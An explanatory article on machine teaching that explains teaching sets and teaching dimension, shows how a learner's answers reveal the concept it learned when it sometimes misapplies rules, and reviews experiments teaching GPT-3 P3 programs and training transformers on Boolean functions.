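# Using teaching sets to infer what concept a language model has learned

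## Teaching sets, and what a learner's answers reveal

A teaching set is a small collection of labelled examples that fits one rule and none of its rivals. For instance, someone could convey "even number" without saying it by marking a few numbers as belonging or not belonging, chosen to rule out competing rules. The idea comes from machine teaching, a branch of learning theory that asks which examples a helpful teacher should choose, whereas most learning theory deals with examples that arrive at random. Language models learn rules from a handful of examples in a prompt, and researchers now use teaching sets to convey a rule to them with as few examples as possible. Researchers also remove the labels and ask a model to supply them, to find out which rule it has learned.

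Questioning a model is harder than teaching it, because a wrong answer can mean either that the model learned the wrong rule or that it learned the right rule and misapplied it. The classical theory of teaching sets assumes that learners never misapply a rule they have learned, so its definitions need some adjustment to fit language models.

### Choosing examples that leave one concept

A *concept* is a rule that sorts every possible example into "in" or "out". (Some experiments with language models define a concept more broadly, as a rule that turns every input into an output, as a short computer program does.) The *hypothesis class* is the set of concepts the learner can consider. A concept is *consistent* with a labelled example if it gives that example the same label. A *teaching set* for a target concept is a set of labelled examples such that the target is the only concept in the class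 consistent with all of them.

Two pairs of researchers arrived at this definition independently. Shinohara and Miyano called such a set a "key" in *Teachability in Computational Learning* (1990; journal version 1991). Goldman and Kearns called it a "teaching sequence" in *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1992; journal version 1995), and some later papers call it a "witness set". Goldman and Kearns also supplied the standard measure of difficulty. The *teaching dimension* of a concept is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of a class is the largest such size among its concepts. They required the examples to work for every consistent learner, however it chooses among the concepts that still fit. This rules out private codes, such as an agreement that the seventh number on a list stands for the seventh concept.

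A class of four concepts over the whole numbers from 1 to 10 is enough to show how this works. 1 counts as a power of two because it equals 2 to the power 0.

| Concept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | out | in | out | in | out | in | out | in | out | in |
| multiple of 4 | out | out | out | in | out | out | out | in | out | out |
| power of two | in | in | out | in | out | out | out | in | out | out |
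| at least 6 | out | out | out | out | out | in | in | in | in | in |

No single example is enough to teach "even". The labels "8 in", "3 out" and "5 out" each fit all four concepts. "4 in", "7 out" and "9 out" each rule out only "at least 6", while "1 out" rules out only "power of two". Even the most informative examples leave one other concept possible. After "2 in", the learner may think the concept is "power of two", and after "6 in" or "10 in", it may think the concept is "at least 6". Only "even" fits both "2 in" and "6 in", so those two examples are enough to teach it. Eight other pairs are also enough, including "1 out" with "2 in". "Power of two" needs just one example (1 in), as does "at least 6" (7 in), and "multiple of 4" needs two (2 out, 4 in). No concept needs more than two examples, so the teaching dimension of the class is 2.

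With four concepts, one can work this out by hand. In general, the task is a set cover problem, in which each example rules out some rivals and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. Shinohara and Miyano proved that finding a smallest teaching set is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. They also showed that a greedy teacher, who at each step picks the example that rules out the most remaining rivals, gets a set larger than the smallest by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of concepts. For "even", the greedy teacher could begin with 2, which rules out two of the three rivals, and finish with 6.

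A class of very simple concepts can still be hard to teach. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) discusses a class of eleven concepts over the numbers 1 to 10, made up of the ten concepts "only the number k" and the concept "nothing at all". One positive example teaches any of the first ten. "Nothing at all" takes ten negative examples, because any number not shown might be the single member. Goldman and Kearns had already proved that when a class is this hard to teach, the difficulty always comes from one concept, and removing that concept lowers the teaching dimension to 1. A learner who trusts the teacher to be helpful would need fewer examples than the classical definition requires. After seeing one negative example, it could conclude that no positive example existed, since a helpful teacher would have shown it. What a learner infers from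 examples therefore depends partly on what it believes about whoever chose them.

A teaching set can need far fewer examples than a random sample. For example, two rules about pairs of ten-digit binary numbers, "the left number is at least as large as the right" and "the left number is larger", disagree only when the two numbers are equal, so a teacher can distinguish them with one such pair. Only one pair in 1,024 has equal numbers, and a theorem in *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) implies that with fewer than 512 randomly drawn pairs, any learner will fail to identify at least one of the two rules at least a quarter of the time.

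### Reading a concept off the answers

In *probe questions*, the questioner asks the learner to label examples itself. Suppose the learner says that 2 is in, 6 is out and 8 is in. Of the four candidate concepts, only "power of two" fits these answers. "Even" would put 6 in, "multiple of 4" would put 2 out, and "at least 6" would do both.

The 8 doesn't help tell the four concepts apart, since all of them contain it. The numbers 2 and 6 are enough. A learner that includes both holds "even", one that includes only 2 holds "power of two", one that includes only 6 holds "at least 6", and one that includes neither holds "multiple of 4". Goldman and Kearns, drawing on their earlier work with Robert Schapire, call a list that separates the whole class in this way a universal identification sequence. A teacher knows the target and can choose a teaching set to fit it, but a questioner doesn't yet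 know what the learner believes and needs a list that works for every concept in the class. Such a list can require far more examples. If the class consists of the ten concepts "only the number k", without "nothing at all", then one example teaches any of them, but a fixed list of questions that tells all ten apart must contain nine numbers.

So far we have assumed that the learner applies its concept perfectly. Suppose instead that it misjudges each number independently 10% of the time, whichever concept it holds. The answers then can't rule out any concept completely, because a learner whose concept is "even" would also give the three answers above if it misjudged 6. The questioner can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each concept is, by multiplying its *prior* (how likely it was before any answers) by the probability of the observed answers under that concept, then scaling the results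 so that they add up to 1. With equal priors, the calculation is as follows.

| Concept | 2 in | 6 out | 8 in | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| power of two | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| even | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.09 |
| multiple of 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.09 |
| at least 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

For a given error rate p, the product for each concept depends only on how many of the n answers conflict with it. If m answers conflict, the product is pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. *Active Diagnosis under Persistent Noise with Unknown Noise Distribution* (Bellala, Bhavnani and Scott, 2011) uses this formula for diagnosis from unreliable symptoms and shows that, with equal priors, the candidates rank the same at every error rate below one half. A questioner who does not know the exact rate can therefore still rank them. Their probabilities, however, do depend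 on the rate. At an error rate of 30%, "power of two" still comes first in the example, but with probability 0.49, and "even" and "multiple of 4" rise to 0.21 each.

The question about 8 is also useful if the learner can slip. All four concepts include 8, so the answer can't help choose among them, but an "out" would mean that the learner had either slipped or was following a rule from outside the class.

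### The wrong rule, or the right rule misapplied

In *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) separate two kinds of error by the direction of the inference. Induction goes from facts to rules, such as from "2 and 6 are in the set" to "the set is the even numbers". An *inductive error* is settling on the wrong concept after seeing the examples. Deduction, in their narrow sense, goes from rules to facts, such as from "the set is the even numbers" to "10 is in the set". A *deductive error* is misjudging whether a particular example fits a given concept. The *total teaching error* is how often the learner ends up with the wrong answer after a teaching set, whatever the cause.

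They give deductive errors a separate rate for each pair of concept and example, because some checks are harder than others. A learner is more likely to misjudge whether 8250715087503 is prime than whether it is even or whether 27 is prime. These rates affect which examples a teacher should choose. In their illustration, the target is "ends in 7" and one rival is "prime". The example "27 in" should remove the rival, since 27 is 3 times 9, but a learner that mistakes 27 for a prime one time in ten will sometimes keep it. The example "13 out" removes the same rival with an error rate of one in a hundred.

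A single wrong answer can't show whether a learner picked up the wrong concept or misapplied the right one. Suppose a teacher who wants to teach "even" shows "2 in, 6 in" and asks about 10, and the learner says "out". Suppose also that such learners end up with "even" nine times in ten and "power of two" otherwise, and that they misjudge a number one time in ten. The probability that the learner holds "even" and slipped is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability that it holds "power of two" and applied it correctly is also 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the two explanations are equally likely. The total error rate of 18% doesn't separate them either, because a learner that always found the right concept but slipped 18% of the time would have the same rate, as would one that never slipped but found the wrong concept 18% of the time. Even a correct answer leaves a small doubt, since with probability 0.1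 × 0.1 = 0.01 the learner holds "power of two", slips, and so gets 10 right.

Deductive and inductive errors also mix earlier, while the learner is still looking for a concept, because it has to check examples against concepts to find one. Suppose a learner goes through the four concepts and discards each one that seems to conflict with an example, and each check independently fails 10% of the time. Shown "2 in, 6 in", it will wrongly discard "even" in 19% of cases, and "even" will be the only concept left in just 66%. Deductive errors can therefore cause an inductive error even when the teaching set is good. Telle and colleagues point out that such a learner can't recover from wrongly discarding the right concept, because it never reconsiders a concept it has discarded.

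### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question quickly reduces the effect of errors if they are independent from one asking to the next. If a learner is wrong 10% of the time, its majority answer is wrong 2.8% of the time over three askings and 0.9% over five. In the four-concept example, a learner that answers "2 in" three times and "6 out" three times holds "power of two" with probability 0.997, up from 0.81. If it held "even" instead, it would have to make the same error on 6 three times in a row, which has a probability of 0.001.

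Bellala and colleagues contrast this with what they call persistent noise, where repeating a question brings the same answer. Their example is a first responder who tries to identify a toxic chemical by asking a victim about symptoms. A victim who has mistaken one symptom for another will give the same wrong answer each time. If the learner's errors are of this kind, a second "6 out" adds no evidence, and the probability of "power of two" stays at 0.81 however many times the question is repeated.

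A language model may well make both kinds of error, those that vary between askings and those that recur. Developers usually let a model choose its words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw different answers. Repeating the prompt averages out that randomness and shows the model's usual answer to the item, which need not be the correct application of its rule. If a model that has learned "even" gets a certain number wrong 60% of the time, the majority of five answers will be wrong 68% of the time. When answers to the same item change between askings, they cannot all come from a fixed concept applied without error. Consistently wrong answers could come from either a wrong concept or a stable misapplication of the right one.

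Asking about a different number often helps more than asking about the same one again. In the example, 10 separates the four concepts just as 6 does, so a questioner who suspects a fixed slip on 6 can ask about 10 instead. This works if the slips on the two numbers are independent. If they are connected, even asking about all ten numbers may not identify the concept. For example, a learner might hold "even" but consistently and wrongly believe that 1 is even and that 6 and 10 are odd. It would include 1, 2, 4 and 8 and exclude the rest, as would a learner that holds "power of two" and makes no mistakes.

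Separating these two learners requires different evidence. One option is to ask the learner to write down the rule it inferred. This *stated rule* may differ from the rule its answers follow. Another option is to give the learner the rule and ask it only to apply it, as Telle and colleagues did when they asked a small OpenAI model the same divisibility questions 20 times each.

### What the questioner has to know

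Inferring "power of two" from "2 in, 6 out, 8 in" assumes that the questioner knows the learner's hypothesis class and prior, and that the learner checks examples correctly.

What a learner's answers reveal depends mostly on the hypothesis class, the set of concepts the learner is assumed to choose from. "Not a multiple of 3" also puts 2 and 8 in and 6 out, but the list of four concepts did not include it. "Leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3" fits as well. If every possible way to sort ten numbers counts as a concept, there are 1,024 concepts, and three error-free answers still leave 128. The teaching dimension of that unrestricted class is 10, so the teaching set must include all ten numbers. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model might learn, and *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) proves that a teacher who does not know the class and cannot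 question the learner may have to label every example there is. A set that works on one learner may also fail on another. György and colleagues show that for any linear rule over d yes-or-no features, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples leads one standard type of classifier to exactly that rule. They expect a neural network trained on the same examples to do very poorly.

Even when the concept class is right, the prior can change which concept we infer from a learner's answers. Suppose "even" has a prior probability of three quarters and the other three concepts have one twelfth each. At a 10% error rate, the answers "2 in, 6 out, 8 in" then leave "even" and "power of two" tied at 0.47. At any higher error rate, "even" leads despite the conflicting answer. The same prior helps a teacher. *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching* (Simon and Telle, 2023) analyses learners that return the concept with the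 highest product of prior and likelihood. If such a learner leans towards "even", it needs only the example "2 in" to learn that concept, because its prior settles the choice between "even" and "power of two". A learner's preferences can also change during teaching. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) models learners that prefer a next guess close to their current one, so the order of the examples can matter.

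Researchers have tried to measure how far priors can differ between people and a language model with the number game, which Tenenbaum introduced in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999). A player sees a few numbers that satisfy a hidden rule and judges which others satisfy it too. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave 255 sets of one to four numbers to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. For each set, they asked it ten times whether each number from 1 to 100 fit the rule, and compared the results with a public record of people's answers. Given a single number, people also said yes to its neighbours and to numbers that shared a mathematical property with it, whereas o1-mini mostly said yes only to the number itself.

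Bazigaran and Sohn then fitted a Bayesian model to both sets of answers, with a prior divided between mathematical rules and plain intervals such as "20 to 30". The best fit put 0.9 of the prior on rules for people and all of it on rules for o1-mini. The o1-mini figure is less reliable because the model fitted its answers less well. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different), the fitted model was 0.30 away from people's answers and 0.49 away from o1-mini's. A version with no prior, which selects the concept that makes the examples most probable, was closer to o1-mini's answers (0.42) but much further from people's (0.66). So o1-mini may have had a prior that favoured rules, or it may not have weighed concepts in this way at all. Three other models of that period, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the small Llama 3, gave even less orderly answers, and these results may not hold for the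 much stronger models of 2026.

In their Bayesian model, the learner also believes that examples are random draws from the concept, which favours narrow concepts. Shown 4 and 8 as positive examples from the four-concept class, a learner with equal priors and no such belief is undecided between "multiple of 4", "power of two" and "even". A learner with the belief gives "multiple of 4" a probability of 0.71. That concept has only two members, so two random draws from it produce 4 and then 8 with probability 1/4, compared with 1/16 for "power of two" and 1/25 for "even". A questioner who has the right class and prior but is wrong about this belief will still misread the learner.

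A learner can have a modest error rate and still be reliable enough, provided its errors are random and the questioner knows roughly how common they are for each concept. For simplicity, the example used a 10% error rate for every concept. If the same learner instead misjudged 30% of numbers when applying "power of two", 1% when applying "even" and 10% when applying the other two, the answers "2 in, 6 out, 8 in" would give "power of two" a probability of 0.77, "multiple of 4" 0.18 and "even" only 0.02. With the uniform rate, the same answers left "even" tied for second place.

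## Teaching GPT-3 short programs with the fewest possible examples

In *Think Big, Teach Small*, Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues (2021) were the first to try minimal teaching sets on language models. They used short computer programs as concepts and found the smallest set of examples that would teach each program to an idealised learner, which always chooses the shortest program that fits the examples. They then gave the same examples to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The minimal sets usually weren't enough for GPT-3, though they would have been if it had ranked programs the same way and applied them without error. The team concluded that GPT-3's prior differed from the idealised learner's, but they did not check whether it could apply the programs correctly.

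### Choosing the shortest program

When concepts are programs, infinitely many of them fit any finite set of examples, so the learner needs a preference to choose among them. Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri worked this out for P3, a programming language with seven instructions, in *The teaching size* (2019). A P3 program works on a tape that holds a string of 0s and 1s, with blank cells on both sides. A pointer starts on the first character.

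| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | move the pointer one cell right or left |
| `+` and `-` | change the symbol under the pointer to the next or previous one in the cycle 0, 1, blank |
| `o` | print the symbol under the pointer, or stop if it is a blank |
| `[` and `]` | repeat the instructions in between until the pointer is on a blank |

The program `o` prints the first character of the string. `[o>]` copies the whole string by printing a character, moving right and repeating until it reaches a blank. P3 is small, but it can express any computation.

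The learner runs through all P3 programs from shortest to longest, with a fixed alphabetical order among programs of equal length, and returns the first one that gives the right output for every example. It abandons any program that runs for too long, since some never stop. The teacher therefore only has to rule out programs earlier in the list. For example, "left shift" moves the first character of a string to the end and needs 11 instructions. The pair '0100' → '1000' alone doesn't teach it, because a seven-instruction program that drops the first character and always adds a 0 gives the same output. Adding the pair '10010' → '00101' rules that program out.

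### Counting symbols instead of examples

Teaching dimension is a poor measure of effort when examples are strings, because a single example can be very long. *Teaching size* is the total length of the examples in bits, counting both inputs and outputs. (In the experiments, the researchers just counted the 0s and 1s.) Ferri's 2021 slides, *Comparing Learning Systems with Machine Teaching*, use the program `+[o>]-o` as an illustration. The single pair '0000' → '10001', which has nine symbols, is enough to teach it. Two shorter pairs with four symbols in total also teach it: the empty string → '01', and '1' → '1'. The single pair is therefore better by teaching dimension but worse by teaching size. The 2019 paper also shows that some concepts need only one example but have an arbitrarily large teaching size.

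Measuring by size also makes the teacher's search manageable. Although there are infinitely many single examples, there are only finitely many example sets of any given size. The teacher can go through the sets from smallest to largest, work out which program the learner would return for each, and record the set whenever the program is new. This list is called a teaching book. Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri went through 17,252 example sets of at most seven symbols each and found 5,062 different programs. Of these, 663 needed one pair and 147 needed four. Measured in bits, the examples were usually shorter than the program they taught, although Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Conditional Teaching Size*, point out that this saving is bounded.

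### One pair and the rules that fit it

Concept c4 in the GPT-3 experiment is the program `o+oo`. If the input starts with 0, the program prints 0, changes that cell to 1 and prints 1 twice, so the output is '011'. If the input starts with 1, the program prints 1, changes the cell to a blank and stops. The minimal teaching set is the single pair '0' → '011'.

That pair is enough for the idealised learner because no other program of four or fewer instructions turns '0' into '011'. But many other rules fit the pair. The table lists three of them and how many of c4's five test items each would get right.

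| Rule | Output for '100' | Test items right |
|---|---|---|
| if the string starts with 0, print 011; otherwise print 1 (the target) | 1 | 5 |
| always print 011 | 011 | 3 |
| copy the string and add 11 | 10011 | 0 |
| replace every 0 with 011 | 1011011 | 1 |

The rule "always print 011" is simpler than the target in English but longer in P3, because the program has to find a blank cell before it can print a known symbol. The obvious way to write it, `<+o+oo`, takes six instructions. Copying the string and appending 11 can be written in seven, as `[o>]-oo`. A learner that judges simplicity in English would have good reason to prefer either rule to the target, so the minimal set works only if teacher and learner rank the candidates alike. Adding the pair '10' → '1' would rule out all three rivals.

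Jaimovitch-López and colleagues chose P3 because it is so unlike the languages their learners use. They appeal to the invariance theorem, under which the lengths of a concept's shortest descriptions in two suitable languages differ by at most a constant that depends only on the languages. They acknowledge that this constant can be very large. For programs of one to eight instructions, it could easily exceed every difference in length between them, so the theorem gives little reason to expect the rankings to match.

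### Eight concepts, then three hundred

The team picked eight programs at random from the teaching book, one of each length from one to eight instructions, and grouped them into four levels of complexity. For each program, a learner first saw the minimal set of one to three pairs and predicted the outputs for five new strings. It answered the same five questions again after seeing two more pairs, and a third time after another three. Each learner made 120 predictions in total.

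Thirty unpaid volunteers took part, along with two older kinds of program-learning system. MagicHaskeller searches systematically for programs in the language Haskell, strongly favoring simple ones, and Louise learns logic programs in Prolog. The language models were GPT-2 and four sizes of GPT-3. The team took the most common of 40 answers from GPT-2, and ran each size of GPT-3 both with and without randomness in its choice of words.

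The averages below are over the eight concepts, calculated from the figures in the supplement. GPT-3 here is the largest version with no randomness.

| Learner | Minimal set | Two more pairs | Five more pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 31% | 48% | 58% |
| Louise | 26% | 41% | 51% |
| GPT-2 | 22% | 38% | 46% |
| People | 20% | 38% | 50% |
| MagicHaskeller | 0% | 25% | 25% |

These numbers come from few questions. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues left out test items whose correct output was the empty string, because people left blanks when they didn't know the answer and meaningless output from the models could also become a blank. This removed 14 of the 40 items and left only one for the concept with six instructions.

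They therefore ran GPT-3 on 300 concepts, without the human comparison. Its mean accuracy was 18.4% with the minimal sets, 30.9% with two more pairs and 43.4% with all the examples. With all the examples, it got 75% right for the simplest concepts (one or two instructions) and 22% for the most complex (seven or eight). Always giving the most common output among the examples would have scored below 7% at every level of complexity.

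The three means weight each level of complexity equally, although P3 has only five distinct concepts at the simplest level and the sample had 150 at the most complex. If each concept counts equally instead, GPT-3's mean accuracy falls to about 11% with a minimal set, and to about 23% and 29% in the other two conditions.

Minimal sets worked better than random examples of the same total size, except on the most complex concepts. In a separate run with 125 concepts, GPT-3 scored 33% on the simplest concepts after a minimal set and 18% after a random one. The advantage shrank at the middle levels and reversed for the most complex concepts, where GPT-3 scored 5% after a minimal set and 16% after a random one. The team attributes the reversal to random examples that happened to share outputs with the test items. When they controlled for the most frequently repeated outputs, the 16% fell to 7%.

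### Comparing which questions learners get wrong

Two learners with the same score may fail on different questions. To compare them, the team used the phi coefficient, which measures how strongly success by one learner goes with success by the other. Suppose both are right on a items, only the first on b, only the second on c, and neither on d. Then

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

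A phi of 1 means that two learners succeed and fail on exactly the same items, and a phi of 0 means that their successes are unrelated. The team also counted how often one learner was right and the other wrong, but that figure depends heavily on how accurate the learners are. Two learners with unrelated mistakes differ on 18% of items if each is right 90% of the time and on 50% if each is right half the time, though phi is 0 in both cases.

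By this measure, GPT-3 and one variant of Louise resembled people most closely. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues infer that GPT-3's higher scores didn't come from departing from human priors, and that it may just have been more robust than people. That seems too strong, because phi depends only on whether each answer is right. If a person answers '011' for the string '100' and GPT-3 answers '10011', they are probably following different rules, yet phi counts this as agreement. Almost any two learners would also show some correlation if a few questions were easy for everyone. Comparing priors would require comparing the wrong answers.

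### Asking for the rule

The team also asked people and GPT-3 to explain the concepts. As the concepts became more complex, people explained fewer of them correctly, and their correct explanations got longer. The team tried several kinds of prompt with GPT-3, including a request for Python code and a set of worked examples with explanations, but none produced an answer they considered usable.

The supplement lists 120 explanations from GPT-3, 11 of them rated correct. Nine of those 11 are "return the input's second character", given for the concept that does this. But GPT-3 gave the same explanation for most of the other concepts too, so it may have been repeating a stock phrase modelled on the sample explanations in the prompt. After seeing all six examples of "print the first character", it wrongly gave the second-character explanation all five times, although the largest version answered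 every test question for that concept correctly. GPT-3's explanations were therefore little help in working out what rule its answers followed.

### Wrong ranking or wrong application

The minimal sets were rarely enough, so Jaimovitch-López and colleagues argue that none of the learners had a prior that perfectly matched P3's. The argument is sound for a learner that never misapplies a rule. MagicHaskeller is close to such a learner, since a computer runs the programs it finds, and it got no scored items right from the minimal sets. Returning the input unchanged is about as simple as a Haskell program can be, so a learner that prefers simple Haskell programs would probably read '0' → '0' as copying, whereas the P3 learner reads it as "print the first character". After two more pairs, MagicHaskeller got everything right for the two simplest concepts. So a preference for simplicity isn't enough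 to learn from the minimal sets if the learner measures simplicity in a language other than P3.

GPT-3 might have had the same problem, but it could also have found the right rule and applied it badly. The improvement with more examples fits the first explanation, since more examples rule out more rival rules, but it also fits the second, since extra examples may make the task clearer or the rule easier to apply. The team notes that language models often benefit more from several examples than from a single long one. Their tie-breaking method works against this because it favours sets that come first alphabetically, which often use the empty string as an input. A prompt with nothing after the word "Input" could confuse a model whatever its prior.

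Some results in the supplement suggest misapplication. The team tested GPT-3 on four concepts that use loops. It learned to copy a string from two examples but never learned to double each character or repeat the whole string, and it reached only 20% on reversing a string after all the examples. A person would probably recognize "reverse the string" from several examples. GPT-3 may have recognized it too but been unable to carry it out, especially since it reads text in chunks that can span several characters.

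The choice of symbols also mattered. When the team replaced 0 and 1 with "Apple" and "Banana", accuracy on the concepts with three and four instructions rose from 47% to 100% with all the examples. So those examples were enough for GPT-3 to answer correctly, and its trouble with the original version had something to do with digits. It may have preferred different rules for digits, or followed the same rules less reliably. On the simplest concepts the change of symbols had the opposite effect, cutting accuracy with the minimal sets from 80% to 12.5%. (Both comparisons involve fewer than ten scored items.)

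Random slips seem to explain only a small part of the failures. GPT-2's answers were right 17% of the time on average after the minimal sets, and taking the most common of 40 answers raised this to 22%. But a majority vote can't remove mistakes that recur. The team could have measured those by telling the models the rule and asking them to apply it to the test strings, much as Telle and colleagues later did for divisibility.

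Without that check, it is reasonable to blame mismatched priors for a good part of the failure with minimal sets, where many sensible rules fit, but not to estimate how much. The failures that remained after six or more examples are harder to interpret. The missing check also weakens the evidence that GPT-3 had acquired a preference for simplicity, the "Occam's razor" of the paper's subtitle. GPT-3's accuracy fell as programs got longer, as such a preference would predict, but longer programs are also harder to carry out. The largest model did not do best overall, either. In the 300-concept run with all the examples, the second-smallest GPT-3 beat it at every level except the simplest.

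### Many programs for one concept

Later theory takes up a further complication for the idealised learner, which is that different programs can compute the same thing. In P3, `+-o` changes a symbol, changes it back and prints it, so it behaves exactly like `o`. No example can separate the two, and no general method can decide whether two programs in a language like P3 are equivalent. A teacher who doesn't know that `+-o` and `o` are equivalent could search forever for an example that teaches `+-o`.

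In *When Redundancy Matters*, Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues (2026) propose teaching individual programs instead of concepts. In the 2019 method, which they call Eager, the learner always returns the simplest program that fits the examples. In their alternative, Greedy, the teacher assigns the smallest example set to the simplest program that fits it, removes both, and repeats with what remains. The learner knows this, so it can rule out any program that the teacher would have taught with an earlier set. Suppose the teacher has already assigned '0' → '0' to `o`. An Eager learner shown '1' → '1' would still answer `o`, but a Greedy learner would choose another program that fits, such as `o<`, which prints the first character and then moves the pointer without affecting the output.

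In the 2024 preprint, Ferri and colleagues compared the methods on all 6,548 usable P3 example sets of up to six symbols. Eager taught 2,032 programs, while Greedy taught 6,548, one for each set. Many of the extra programs may express the same concept in different forms, and nobody can count the distinct concepts among them. Concepts could be counted for the 256 true-or-false functions of three variables, each written in just one way, and Greedy taught all of them while Eager taught 219.

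Eager's disadvantage depends more on where duplicate programs fall in the order than on how many there are. When equivalent programs are next to each other, Eager and Greedy use nearly the same examples for the concepts they both teach. Greedy can often use smaller sets when many different concepts are mixed together near the top of the list. In P3, Greedy used smaller sets for only 6.6% of the programs that both methods taught.

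Questioning a language model can show at most which function it computes, not how it represents that function. But the representation determines which rules are short for the model, and so which rule a preference for simplicity would favour when several fit the examples.

### Simplicity and program writing in newer models

The GPT-3 results are from 2021, and later studies have tested much stronger models. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, study simplicity directly by asking models to state their hypotheses. Each problem describes an invented world of categories, leaves out some facts, and lists observations that those facts would explain. Given that several members of a category are hairy, for example, a model might propose that everything in the category is hairy. An answer is weakly correct if it explains all the observations and strongly correct if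 it matches the simplest explanation, which the researchers know because they removed the facts.

They also score how economical an explanation is. The score is the average number of times each of its hypotheses is used to explain the observations, divided by the same average for the simplest explanation. In their example, the simplest explanation has three hypotheses, each used three times. A rival explanation has five hypotheses used ten times in total, an average of two, so it scores 2/3.

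When one fact was missing from a simple world, every model got over 80% right by both measures. With several facts missing and more layers of categories, models often found an explanation that worked but missed the simplest one. A later revision includes OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, which did better than the older models but showed the same gap between weak and strong accuracy. Weak accuracy was often nearly perfect for the simpler worlds, but strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the worlds became more complex. Common mistakes included restating an observation as if it explained itself and proposing separate rules for several subcategories where one general rule would do. Worked examples of similar difficulty helped somewhat.

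On this evidence, these models still didn't reliably choose the simplest hypothesis, even where simplicity was clearly defined, though they may have improved on GPT-3 in many other ways. It is therefore still risky for a teacher to rely on a preference for simplicity to rule out rival hypotheses. The test also doesn't show how the models would do on P3, since the hypotheses it used are logical statements, not programs.

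Jaimovitch-López and colleagues suspected that larger models might never master complex concepts with loops from a few examples. Newer systems often avoid the difficulty of carrying out a loop by having the model write a program for a computer to run. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, by Trelis, describes several that attempt the ARC puzzles, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. SOAR, a method used with a group of openly available models, solved over 55% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. Two developers using Grok 4, a 2025 model, scored in the high 20s on the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

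One of the two had the model write Python, and the other had it write instructions in ordinary language. A computer can check a Python program against every example and run it on the test grid without slips. If the program fits all the examples but gives the wrong output on the test grid, it expresses the wrong rule. A model still has to follow written instructions, so a wrong answer could again come from either the rule or its application.

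## Learning logical rules from chosen examples

The programs in the previous section came from an infinite list, and nobody knew which of them GPT-3 could consider. Logical rules over a few yes-or-no features are easier to control, because researchers can list every rule of a given kind and work out which ones fit a set of examples. They can also train a small model from scratch only on such rules. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) did all of this in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, and began some of their prompts with a teaching set.

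### Four examples for "x1 and not x3"

Their concepts are Boolean functions, which take a string of bits such as 1010 and return 1 ("in") or 0 ("out"). A *conjunction* requires certain bits to have certain values and ignores the rest. "x1 and not x3" requires the first bit to be 1 and the third to be 0. With four bits and three options for each (require 1, require 0 or ignore it), there are 3⁴ = 81 conjunctions, including the one that ignores every bit and accepts every string. Four chosen examples are enough to distinguish "x1 and not x3" from the other 80.

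| Example | Conjunctions it removes | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 in | all that contain "not x1", "x2", "x3" or "x4" | 16 |
| 1101 in | the remaining ones that contain "not x2" or "not x4" | 4 |
| 0000 out | "accept everything" and "not x3" | 2 |
| 1010 out | "x1" | 1 |

The two positive examples agree only on the first and third bits, which shows that no other bit matters. Each negative example then changes one of those two bits, which shows that the rule requires it. The same method teaches any conjunction of k conditions with k + 2 examples. Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that the teaching dimension for n bits is n + 2, but it is n + 1. Only one input satisfies a conjunction that mentions every bit, so the two positive examples are the same and n + 1 examples are enough.

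A *parity* function picks out some of the bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If the learner knows that exactly two of four bits count, two examples are enough to teach the parity of x1 and x3. "1000 in" leaves three of the six possible pairs, and "0010 in" leaves one. If any number of bits may count, the learner still doesn't know whether x2 and x4 do, so the teacher has to add "0100 out" and "0001 out".

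### Conjunctions are easy to find and parity is not

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Each training sequence used a newly drawn function. The model predicted the label of each input and then received the correct label before the next input. There are more than 22 trillion conjunctions of 28 bits, so training almost never repeated one, and the model had to learn a general method for working out a conjunction from the examples in the sequence.

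The table gives accuracy on the last input of a sequence. The nearest-neighbour method copies its answer from the most similar inputs seen so far.

| Kind of function | Bits | Inputs | Always "out" | Nearest neighbour | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conjunction | 28 | 70 | 70% | 81% | 100% |
| any of three conjunctions | 28 | 100 | 56% | 80% | 95% |
| majority of certain bits | 28 | 100 | 56% | 68% | 92% |
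| weighted vote | 20 | 70 | 51% | 70% | 86% |
| parity of 2 bits | 10 | 140 | 51% | 82% | 54% |
| parity of any bits | 20 | 140 | 49% | 49% | 51% |

The transformer did no better than guessing on parity, even though it had seen 139 examples, more than enough to identify the function. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining parity functions, so for 20 bits about 22 examples are enough on average. Gaussian elimination, a standard method, would have found the function by treating the examples as equations.

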